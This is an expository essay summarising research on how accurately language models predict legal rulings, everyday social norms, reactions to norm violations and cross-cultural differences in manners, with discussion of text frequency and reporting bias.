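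Some of the judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, where a vaguer standard selects the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both friends lived. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic.

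GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each picked the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The judges picked it 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They did not clearly favour the more sympathetic party, but they seem to have disliked the cap. They applied the cap in 31% of their cases, although the law required it in 46%. The shortfall was larger under the vague standard (17 percentage points) than under the firm rule (8 points).

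Posner and Saran doubt that all of these departures were errors. The South Dakota standard lets a court weigh several connections to a state, and one judge gave sensible reasons for choosing the state where the accident happened. Others may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two thirds of her damages. Many judges outside the experiment also dislike caps on damages, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019.

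Older models were less consistent. GPT-4o followed the law in 90% of runs and, like the judges, tended to avoid the cap. GPT-4.1 followed the law in only 50% of runs, because it always chose the state where the friends lived. That choice was correct in every South Dakota run, but in Wyoming the written rule it was given pointed to the other state, so it was wrong every time. It seems to have applied a general idea of what such rules are like, as a model might with Ryhaven's ban on leaning out of windows.

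Judges and models were both given the legal sources and both sides' arguments, so the experiment tested whether they applied the law, not whether they remembered it. A perfect score on one well-prepared case also doesn't settle whether a model should help decide real cases. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

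### The official story

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) also compared GPT-4o with 31 federal judges and 91 law students on an appeal in a war crimes case. Earlier researchers had varied whether the precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant deserved sympathy. When the precedent supported the conviction of a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld it every time, as did 91% of the students but only 40% of the judges. The judges responded to sympathy, which was legally irrelevant, while the model and students mostly responded to the precedent.

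Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They told it that real judges take sympathy into account and that it should too, but its decisions still did not favour sympathetic defendants. When they told it to think like a legal realist, someone who believes that judges do and should look beyond the formal law, it still upheld the conviction and added arguments that the law was good.

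The model also failed to predict the judges' decisions. When it was asked how many of 25 judges would uphold each conviction, its estimate was always 17 or 18, although the real judges had upheld the conviction 40% of the time in one version and 100% in another.

The model worked from summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out details that made a defendant sympathetic. A few newer models that read the full text did respond to sympathy, though not always in the same direction as the judges. In 12 of 14 further runs with different models and settings, the decisions were still closer to the students' than to the judges'.

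One possible explanation is that the models learned from legal texts, which show more about how judges justify their decisions than about how they reach them. None of the judges mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions, even though it evidently influenced them. Published opinions and textbooks likewise present decisions as the result of applying rules, an account Posner and Saran call the "official story". Developers may also have trained the models to respect the law.

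If this is right, a large amount of legal text can make models agree less with people. The same could happen with tenancy. A landlord who refuses to renew a lease because he dislikes the tenant's friends will probably give another reason in his letter, so the written record would not show his real reason.

### When knowing the rule yields agreement with people

The newest models in these experiments keep much closer to the text of the law than judges do, but only slightly closer, if at all, than laypeople do. This difference may be due to the cases. The vignettes stated the purpose of each rule, and taking it into account had no drawback. In the accident case, a judge who followed the law had to leave an injured woman without most of her damages.

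Letter and purpose usually agree in everyday life, when someone plays the drums at 2 a.m. or walks in with dirty boots. Let g be the share of cases in which they agree, and t the share of the remaining cases in which people side with the letter. If people accept the rule, a model that always applies the letter will agree with them in a share

s = g + (1 − g)t

of cases. With t at 60%, s is 98% if letter and purpose agree in 95% of cases, but only 80% if they agree in half. A model that already matched people 85% of the time would gain from applying the rule in the first situation and lose in the second. Dilemmas that people send to a radio programme or post on a forum are probably more like the second, since few people need advice about dirty boots.

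Exact knowledge matters most when a norm depends on a number, as with Ryhaven's quiet hours. Custom may require a landlord to return a deposit reasonably soon, but the 21-day limit comes from California's code. A model's answer must include that limit to agree with Californians who accept it. If Californians have never heard of the limit, the model's precise answer will match the code but not their views.

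Models can give very different advice where the law leaves the choice open, as it does for someone with a noisy neighbour. In an experiment described in Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, researchers asked models whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side could receive full compensation. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The Wisconsin manufacturers Macaulay interviewed would presumably have agreed with Claude while they hoped to keep trading.

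Detailed legal knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the Danish results. Of the legal topics tested in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, models were least accurate on housing, yet neighbour and shared-living conflicts were among the topics where models agreed most with the Danish panel. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so this comparison is only suggestive. But Curran and colleagues expect even more hallucinations about the law in smaller places, and Denmark has fewer people than New South Wales and a language with far fewer speakers. Agreeing with the panel may have required only the general norms that people should be quiet at night and talk to their neighbours before complaining. Models could have learned these as easily from accounts of other people's quarrels as from a tenancy act.

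## How well models predict unwritten everyday norms

Most people know how others would react to someone whistling at a job interview or singing in a lift, though no law forbids either. If models needed written rules to track social norms, they would do badly on norms like these. There are serious arguments that models must do badly on them.

### Why tacit norms might be out of reach

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. They can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but cannot say how. This was an obstacle for early computing, because programmers had to spell out every step, including those nobody could put into words. Many everyday norms, such as how close to stand in conversation, are just as hard to describe.

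Polanyi's point applies much less to a model that learns from examples, because text can reflect a norm without stating it. A novel may never say that people seldom sing in lifts, but if a character sings in one and the other passengers stare at the floor, a model that learns to predict their reaction also learns something about the norm.

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that human intelligence belongs to societies and not to individuals. He compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid around it. Small children pick up their language, their moral code and a sense of what counts as dirty from their families, before they can read. Collins calls such shared knowledge collective tacit knowledge, and he thinks people acquire it by living in the society it belongs to. In his view, learning from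 the internet is no substitute for this upbringing, which language models lack, and developers can only try to socialise a model afterwards by correcting its answers.

Collins thinks language models come much closer to human socialisation than the rule-based programs of the 1980s did, because they learn from human language in bulk. His own research also gives some reason for optimism. He has run "imitation games", in which people from one social group try to pass as members of another, and he holds that someone sufficiently immersed in a group's language can be indistinguishable from a member. He also allows that models might one day get the equivalent of a childhood if they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

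Collins and Thorne (2026) make a narrower version of the argument in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. Collins once sent some gravitational wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. One of them found it professionally written, but they all recognised it as fringe science and ignored it, partly because of its style and partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. Collins and Thorne argue that such judgments depend on years of conversation among experts, which models cannot access.

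Collins and Thorne explain models' progress in the same way. In 2023, ChatGPT failed on an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about three doors. About a year later, models could solve it. Collins and Thorne attribute the improvement to what people had written about the puzzle in the meantime, or to manual corrections, rather than to better reasoning.

On this view, models should do well on tacit norms that people have been writing about for decades, and badly on norms that have so far come up only in conversation. American manners on buses and in churches are well documented, so a good result there would refute only the strong claim that one has to live in a society to know its norms.

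### 555 everyday scenarios

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested models on such manners. They combined 37 behaviours, such as belching and taking a selfie, with 15 situations, including a bus, a church and a family dinner, to make 555 scenarios. The study also had 555 participants, all from the United States. In January 2023 each of them rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), so every scenario got about 40 ratings.

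The models had to estimate, to two decimal places, the average rating Americans would give. The team gave each model every scenario five times and averaged its answers.

GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average human ratings (a correlation of about 0.94). They missed the averages by 0.68 points on the ten-point scale, a smaller error than any participant's. Participants could give only whole numbers, so the team also rounded the model's estimates, and two of the 555 participants then did better than GPT-4.5. The team tested three newer models in August 2025.

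| Model | Average error | Participants with a larger error | The same, with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91%) but had a larger average error. This is possible because a model that rated every scenario exactly one point too high would explain all of the variance but still have an average error of one point. Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82%. Its answers clustered at a few values, such as 2.35 and 7.85, which made them somewhat less precise.

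A model's ability to beat every participant is less surprising than it sounds, because individual ratings varied widely. The standard error of a typical scenario's average was 0.32, which with 40 ratings implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the typical participant was about 1.6 points from the average, so an estimate that always stays fairly close to the average will beat nearly all of them. But GPT-4.5's error is small even without that comparison. Even someone who knew the true national average would have missed the participants' average by about 0.26, because 40 ratings give only a rough estimate.

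Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from language is enough to model a society's norms this well. The result doesn't quite establish that, because these models were later also trained on people's judgements of their answers, which is what Collins means by socialising them afterwards. It is unclear how much of their accuracy comes from text alone, but none of it comes from direct experience of places like buses or churches.

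### Estimating a norm and giving an opinion

The models estimated what others would say, while the participants gave their own ratings. An atheist who sees nothing wrong with playing cards in church might rate it 8, even though she knows that most people would give it a 1 or a 2. The study would count her as badly mistaken about the norm.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference, but reply that people rating appropriateness are reporting what they think the shared standard is more than their personal preference. The mathematician Olle Häggström goes further in *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), describing the game as rigged in favour of humans because what humans typically say defines the right answers. That definition does favour people as a group, but it doesn't help an individual such as the atheist.

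To settle this, the same research group asked 320 people to estimate the norms in the same 555 scenarios, and published the results in 2026 as *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*. The six models tested were still clearly more accurate than the average person. Many people gave extreme ratings, as if every behaviour were simply right or wrong, even though they were supposed to estimate an average. Such ratings are inaccurate where opinion is divided. If half the population would give a scenario a 9 and the other half a 3, the average is 6, and both 0 and 9 are poor estimates.

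The difference in instructions therefore can't explain all of the models' advantage. But beating the average person is a weaker result than beating all 555 participants, and some of that first margin probably did come from the instructions.

Both studies also use the average of people's own opinions as the standard. That average may differ from what people believe about one another's opinions, as it did among the Oregon landlords. Where the two differ, a participant who correctly reported those beliefs would have scored badly.

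Haggstrom also points out that knowing a norm is not the same as being inclined to follow it. The 555 scenarios test only prediction.

### Errors that models share

Models tend to be wrong about the same scenarios. In the 2025 study, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60, with an average of 0.49. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, errors were similar across repeated runs of one model and across different models, so averaging several models' estimates helped little. People's errors were larger but differed from person to person, so averaging their estimates helped a lot. The best estimates came from combining those of people and models.

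A standard formula shows why. If n estimators make errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ, then the typical error of their average is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

times that of a single estimator. With ρ at 0.49, averaging four models reduces the error by 21%, and averaging any number of similar models can't reduce it by more than 30%. If people's errors were completely unrelated, averaging 25 people would reduce the error by 80%. Averaging a model with an equally accurate crowd whose errors are unrelated to the model's reduces it by 29%, about as much as an endless supply of further models would.

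This is another reason not to read much into the models in the Danish study doing well on the same topics. It also means that if a user asks three chatbots about etiquette and gets the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than she may think.

### The largest misses

The table illustrates these errors with the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong. It gives the average human rating and all four models' ratings for each.

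| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | 7.77 | 5.69 | 7.85 | 6.52 |
| Read on a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | 7.64 | 6.67 | 3.25 | 7.52 |
| Run in one's own room | 5.15 | 8.03 | 7.14 | 7.85 | 6.22 |
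| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | 7.85 | 8.28 | 6.85 | 7.35 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 1.25 | 8.00 |

GPT-4.5's worst prediction was for waving to a friend in one's own room, where the other three models came within about a point of the human average. A gap in the text is unlikely to explain the error, because all four models probably had very little writing about waving in bedrooms to learn from. GPT-4.5 may have misread the odd phrase, for instance as waving at a friend who isn't there.

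The models also seem to have misinterpreted reading in church. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models took it to mean private reading during a service, while participants thought of hymns and scripture. Text about scripture readings is plentiful, and GPT-5 rated the scenario higher than people did. The human average may itself combine two interpretations. If people who pictured a hymn book gave a 9 and people who pictured a thriller gave a 2, an average of 6.4 would mean 63% had pictured the hymn book. A model that settles on one interpretation will give a rating near one end or the other, and three of the four did.

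Writing at a job interview fits this explanation even better. Three models rated it between 7 and 8, which would make sense if the candidate were taking notes. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 1.25, which would make sense if she were writing personal letters. The human average is almost exactly between them. "Reading in class" is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean reading the textbook or a novel under the desk. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people and models about the hymn book and the thriller separately. If the errors disappeared, that would show the models could already predict both norms.

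Some of the other misses are harder to explain by the wording. All four models rated kissing at the movies well above the human average. Films and novels often show couples kissing in the back row, as Strimling and colleagues point out, and seldom consider whether it bothers the people nearby. The models also agreed that a candidate may drink water at an interview, while people were lukewarm about it. Career guides may be the reason, if they tell candidates to accept a glass of water.

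All four models erred in the opposite direction on mumbling at the movies, with predictions at least two points too low. The word "mumble" is usually critical, but mumbling may be the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Collins and Thorne describe a related failure they call overshadowing, in which a settled body of writing is so dominant that models miss a small change that makes the usual answer wrong.

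So the misses include both kinds of error, and the two worst are probably misreadings. But ten scenarios out of 555 are weak evidence. They are also GPT-4.5's ten worst, so the comparison makes the other models, which have their own worst misses, look better than they are.

### What happens after someone breaks a norm

Knowing a norm includes knowing what people will do when someone breaks it, as well as knowing that they disapprove. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Right and Wrong* with a dataset called NormReact. Their co-author Bicchieri gives sanctions a role in her definition of a social norm.

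The team took 450 norm violations from *Social Chemistry 101*, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. It asked 871 Americans how other people would react and how they should. The possible reactions were doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person verbally or physically, informing an authority, staying away, praising and celebrating. Participants answered separately for family and close friends, for acquaintances such as coworkers, and for strangers. Six models answered the same questions, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

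People expected strangers to do nothing in 60% of their answers, compared with 38% for acquaintances and 22% for family and close friends. Direct confrontation fell from 35% of answers for family and close friends to 8% for strangers. People thought that a stranger usually has no business interfering, even when the behaviour is plainly wrong.

The models predicted much more punishment than people did. They tended to predict gossip and verbal confrontation for all three groups, although the commercial models and one open-weight model predicted inaction more often for strangers. The open-weight models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what observers should do, the models' answers shifted from gossip to confrontation, whereas people still preferred restraint. The models also predicted more anger, disgust or contempt among observers than people did, but almost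 never shame or guilt, which people sometimes feel when a relative misbehaves.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless rated the wrongness of the violations much as people did. A model can evidently rate wrongness as people do and still mispredict how they respond to it. In Shasta County, it would have rated it wrong for a rancher to let his cattle onto a neighbour's hay, but it might have predicted an angry confrontation when the neighbour actually made a polite phone call.

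Rai and colleagues also report F1 scores for predicting whether observers would impose any sanction at all. The average fell from about 0.8 for family and close friends to 0.48 for strangers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because F1 falls when the thing to be predicted becomes rarer. A model that always predicted a sanction would score

2p / (1 + p),

where p is the share of cases with a sanction. That is 0.88 if p is 78% and 0.57 if p is 40%, which are roughly the shares that people expected for family and for strangers. So the score would fall by about 0.3 even for a model that paid no attention to who was watching. The answers themselves are better evidence that the models are too punitive.

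The human answers are also expectations, not observations of what anyone did. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how readily others enforce norms. Real observers may therefore be even more lenient than the raters expected, which would make the models' predictions less accurate still. The averages for single cases are also rough, because each violation had only about six raters.

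The source of the bias is unclear. Writers may dwell on outrage and leave out the many occasions when someone noticed and said nothing. Developers may also have rewarded decisive answers and open condemnation in later training. Rai and colleagues tested only models that had been through this later training, so they could not separate the two explanations.

If a model overestimates how many people would confront a neighbour over loud drumming, it may make confrontation sound more normal than it is. For someone with a noisy neighbour, that error could matter more than a wrong estimate of how rude the noise is.

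### What remains of the codification hypothesis

Models can predict very accurately how Americans judge simple, widely shared norms that are not written into law, so codification is evidently not necessary for accurate prediction. The advice in the Danish study could therefore have matched the panel's on noisy neighbours even if Denmark had no tenancy acts.

This holds for one society about which people have written an enormous amount. Elsewhere the models' lead over individual people shrinks or disappears. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found that, across 90 societies, four models beat between 46% and 82% of respondents on average. The scenarios are also much simpler than a letter to a radio programme. For example, "Argue at a family dinner" leaves out who started the argument, what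 it was about and who else was there.

Norms that exist only in one small group are a harder test of Collins's argument, because no training text contains them. *SCENE* (2026) placed six models in group chats that had their own norms. The more examples Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen before their first breach, the fewer breaches they committed afterwards, so the stronger models can learn something from taking part in a group. The four open-weight models showed no clear effect. Models corrected themselves less often when the objection was indirect, 61.4% of the time when other members mocked them by parody compared with 80.4% when members objected openly.

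A weaker form of the hypothesis could still be true, that models can learn tacit norms but learn codified ones better. The 555 scenarios could help test this because a few of them involve codified norms. For example, fighting on a sidewalk is generally a crime, and many bus companies have rules about dogs. None of GPT-4.5's ten worst misses obviously involves a codified norm, but this is weak evidence because so few of the scenarios do. If nine out of ten scenarios were tacit, ten drawn at random would all be tacit 35% of the time.

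Researchers would have to code all 555 scenarios and compare the errors on codified and tacit ones with similar levels of human consensus.

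## How often text discusses a norm, and whether that predicts accuracy

Models' accuracy on unwritten American manners suggests another explanation for the Danish results. Models may learn a norm well when people write about it often, whether or not anyone has made it a formal rule. If so, a written rule helps only by adding to the text about the norm, and advice columns about bad guests would help just as much.

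The two explanations often predict the same thing, because people write a lot about many of the norms they codify. Their predictions differ for norms that are codified but rarely written about, or often written about but not codified.

| Norm | Codified? | Documented? | Do models know it, if enacting it is what helps? | Do models know it, if only the amount of text matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
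| Quiet at night | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Queueing at a bakery | No | Yes | Less well | Yes |
| No leaning out of windows in Ryhaven | Yes | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Who sits where at one family's table | No | No | No | No |

The "yes" in the third row is implausible because codifying a norm cannot help a model without text about it. But a model might still learn more from a hundred documents about an enacted rule than from a hundred about a custom, for instance because legal wording is more uniform.

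### Counting mentions of a fact

The best evidence that text frequency matters comes from studies of facts rather than norms. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages, such as the capital of France. OLMo's training text, a mostly English collection called Dolma, is public, so they could estimate how often it states a fact by counting the documents that contain both of the fact's terms, such as "France" and "Paris".

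They tested the model at many points during training. At the last point, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the share of facts it got right rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the document count (r = 0.93). The correlation was weak after 20 to 40 billion tokens but had reached 0.95 after about 125 billion.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that each tenfold increase in text adds about the same amount of accuracy. Suppose a tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points, and a new law leads people to write 1,000 documents about a norm. If 10 documents discussed the norm before, accuracy rises by

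15 × log₁₀(1,010 / 10) ≈ 30 points.

If 100,000 documents discussed a norm before it was codified, codification raises accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Codification would then help a lot with obscure norms but hardly at all with familiar ones. People in many countries write about noisy neighbours, so the Danish tenancy acts may have done little to improve models' accuracy on that topic.

Frequency predicts these overall shares better than it predicts whether the model knows a particular fact. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model knew each fact by checking whether the fact's document count passed a threshold, set separately for each language. Their predictions were right for 60% to 84% of facts, depending on the language. In English they were right for 82%, but the model knew about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting that it knew the fact would have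 been nearly as accurate.

The model also correctly answered questions about many facts that seldom appear in its training text in the language of the question, including 330 in Russian whose counts fell below the threshold. Most of these 330 had apparently carried over from English, especially where the answer was a name or there were few possible answers, such as continents. A model might similarly get a Danish norm right because English writers discuss it, but norms may not carry over as easily as names.

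Liu, Wang and colleagues did not alter the training text to see whether recall changed, so they could not show that frequency was the cause. Facts that people mention often may be easier to recall for other reasons. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) examines other causes of Western bias, including how models split words into tokens.

### Borrowing from better-documented cultures

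A model trained on little text about a culture can still answer questions about it. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) had OLMo complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures was probably eating or wearing. They sampled 300 completions per culture and extracted the foods and clothes.

They then searched Dolma to decide whether the model had learned, for example, that kimonos are Japanese. A document that mentioned kimonos counted as evidence if it mentioned Japan at least as often as all other cultures together, or at least half as often if "Japan" and "kimono" also appeared within about two sentences of each other. The team divided the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention kimonos. They did the same for every other culture if the model had described a neighbour from that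 culture wearing a kimono. If Japan's share was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, they classed the kimono as memorised for Japan.

Cultures mentioned in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The method probably produces some of this correlation, because a culture mentioned in few documents can hardly account for a large share of the documents about any item. Sixty-five of the 110 cultures had no memorised items of clothing.

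When the model had little information about a culture, it named items it associated with other cultures. For example, it named kimonos in answers about South Korea, and it named biryani, which it had memorised for India, in answers about Pakistan, where people do eat it. The more documents discussed a culture's food or clothing, the more often that culture's items appeared in answers about other cultures (rank correlations of 0.72 for food and 0.76 for clothing). Answers about cultures with fewer documents on their food included more dishes borrowed from other cultures (−0.52).

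Most often, though, the model named things that almost anyone might eat or wear, such as chicken or a T-shirt. Such items made up 79% of the responses about food and 91% of those about clothing.

If norms work in the same way, a model trained on little text about visits in some country may describe American manners, or give advice that suits most places, such as asking before you come. That advice happens to be right for Denmark, so a model's answers could match Danes' views on surprise visits even if it had learned nothing about Denmark. But Li, Goel and colleagues tested one fairly small model on food and clothes, and did not measure how many of its answers were wrong.

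### Why writers mention lateness more than punctuality

Even a perfect count of mentions would give a distorted picture of how people behave. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurs almost five times as often as "hugged", and "was late" occurs 15 times as often as "was on time". Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, collected such examples to show that the frequency of an event in text is a poor guide to its frequency in life. If people are late one time in ten, writers must be about 140 times as likely to mention a late arrival as a punctual one. (The true figure is probably lower, because "was late" also occurs in sentences like "it was late and we went home".)

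Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people should say as much as the listener needs and no more. Writers don't specify "a man with two legs", because readers assume it. People also write more about what matters to them, even when it is unsurprising, and leave out trivial things, even when they are unusual. How much they leave out depends on the genre, so a newspaper's sports pages and an encyclopedia distort the world in different ways.

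This makes it harder to learn from text what usually happens. A program that estimated frequency by counting mentions would rate punctuality as rare. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) similarly argues that writers' preference for newsworthy events makes it harder to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

The bias hides what people normally do, so it distorts what Bicchieri calls the empirical expectation. But it also favours text that reveals the normative expectation, what people think one ought to do. Someone who writes "He was late again and didn't even apologise" implies that people should be on time and should apologise when they are late. Complaints, etiquette guides and letters to advice programmes are full of such sentences.

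Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for sentences that reveal expectations. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the speaker expected it to break. Similarly, "she stayed for three weeks and never once did the dishes" implies a norm for guests.

Some norms will still be missing from text. Nobody complains about a norm that nobody breaks, and few people write about one that is broken only in small ways, such as by standing ten centimetres too close. People do write about noise at night, because it is common and keeps them awake.

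The amount of text about a topic is at best part of the explanation for the Danish results. Sleep, neighbours, flatmates and vegan guests all give people something to complain about, but so do other topics on which models did not do especially well. The Reddit forum discussed earlier has nearly four times as many posts about relationships as about roommates, yet relationships were not among the five topics on which models agreed most with the Danish panel.

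Outsiders record some of what locals leave out, as BL did in its leaflet for newcomers to Denmark. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) report in *CARE* that models answered questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture better in the local language than in English, but that the gap was smaller for everyday things that locals take for granted. They think this is likely because locals seldom mention these things, while foreigners ask about them. To collect more questions about norms, they had international students look for social media posts with phrases such as "culture shock" and "most surprised abroad".

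Earlier work found that small models exaggerate reporting bias, but it is unclear whether larger models overcome it. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models on the typical colours of objects, and its results suggested that very large models can overcome some of the bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives less reason for optimism about models that learn from captioned images, because people writing captions seldom mention the number of objects or their positions. Scale may help with norms less than with colours but more than with counts and positions, since writers mention breaches but seldom say how rare they are.

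### How well models know that societies differ

If models learn norms from text, they should estimate differences between societies most accurately when people often write about those differences. Eriksson and colleagues provide the best data for testing this. They asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing or kissing, with 10 situations, such as a party or a public park. Four models estimated the average rating for each scenario in each society. The team asked each model five times and averaged its answers.

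They used two measures to check whether a model's estimates reflected differences between societies. The first, which they call compression, is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by that of the survey averages. The second is the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies. They calculated both for each scenario and then averaged over scenarios. An invented scenario with four societies and three models shows how the two measures differ.

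| | Survey | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Society B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Society C | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
| Society D | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Compression | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Model X ranks the societies perfectly but understates the differences between them. Model Y gets the size of the differences right but ranks the societies no better than chance. Model Z has both problems, and the real models resembled it most. The last column of the next table shows how well each model identified which of the 150 scenarios people within a single society accept.

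| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises the correlations across societies only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The high correlations within societies do not require much local knowledge. A model could probably do quite well by using a single set of norms for the whole world, because people nearly everywhere consider laughing more appropriate at a party than at a funeral.

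The narrow spread may not be a fault in itself, because someone who knows little about how societies differ should keep her estimates close together. Let k be the compression and r the correlation. If a model gets the average over all societies right, then its squared error, as a share of the error from giving every society that same average, is

1 + k² − 2rk.

This is lowest when k equals r. With GPT-5's figures it is 0.98, so distinguishing between societies reduced GPT-5's error by only about 2%. With a compression of 0.27, the reduction would have been about 7%. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over very different scenarios, but it suggests the weak correlation is the more serious problem.

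When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. This resembles how OLMo associated kimonos with cultures other than Japan's, although the models' ratings were not especially close to Americans' survey answers.

### Development and prompt language

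Models made smaller errors in more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77 between a society's Human Development Index score and a model's error. Little or nothing remained of this relationship after Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for two other properties of these societies. People's ratings there varied more from scenario to scenario, as the models' ratings did, and their norms were closer to the average of other societies. The relationship may therefore not reflect text frequency, even though richer countries probably publish more.

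Asking the models in the local language helped a little. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 and reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The estimates also varied more, but still less than the survey averages. In a separate test with four societies, the added variation matched the real differences better for two models but not for the other two.

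Algeria and Saudi Arabia are useful to compare because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models correctly predicted how the two societies' norms differed, whether prompted in English or Arabic. If text in a shared language seldom names the country whose manners it describes, a model may learn the manners but not where they apply.

### What the vulgarity result might mean

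The models told societies apart much better for some behaviours than for others. The survey asked participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would mainly object to. Among the answers that named a moral concern (that the behaviour is vulgar, inconsiderate or lacks sense), Eriksson and colleagues calculated the share that were "vulgar". The table gives this share and GPT-5's average correlation across societies for nine of the 15 behaviours.

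| Behaviour | Share of "vulgar" answers | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Flirting | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Swearing | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Listening to music on headphones | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Arguing | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Bargaining | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Reading the newspaper | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Talking | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Societies may differ more about kissing than about newspapers, which would give models more variation to predict. The researchers therefore controlled for how much societies differ on each scenario, and the partial correlations between vulgarity and accuracy were between 0.48 and 0.54. They first noticed the pattern in GPT-5, then registered it as a prediction and confirmed it in the other three models.

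Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss cultural differences over vulgar behaviour more explicitly, so that models are trained on more text about them. This is plausible, since a travel guide may well warn tourists about kissing in public but is unlikely to compare attitudes to reading the newspaper. They call their interpretation provisional, partly because they had only 15 behaviours. They did not search any training text.

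Vulgarity is also a poor substitute for a count of how often text mentions a behaviour. Writers surely mention talking far more often than flirting, yet models did worst on talking. If text explains the result, it must be text about how the norms differ between countries, and such text may be rare even for very common behaviours.

Kissing, flirting and swearing account for most of the pattern. Their vulgarity shares are all 0.46 or more, while none of the other twelve behaviours exceeds 0.20. Among those twelve, the correlation between vulgarity and GPT-5's accuracy is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. The researchers checked that the result for GPT-5 holds when any one behaviour is removed, but every such check still includes at least two of kissing, flirting and swearing.

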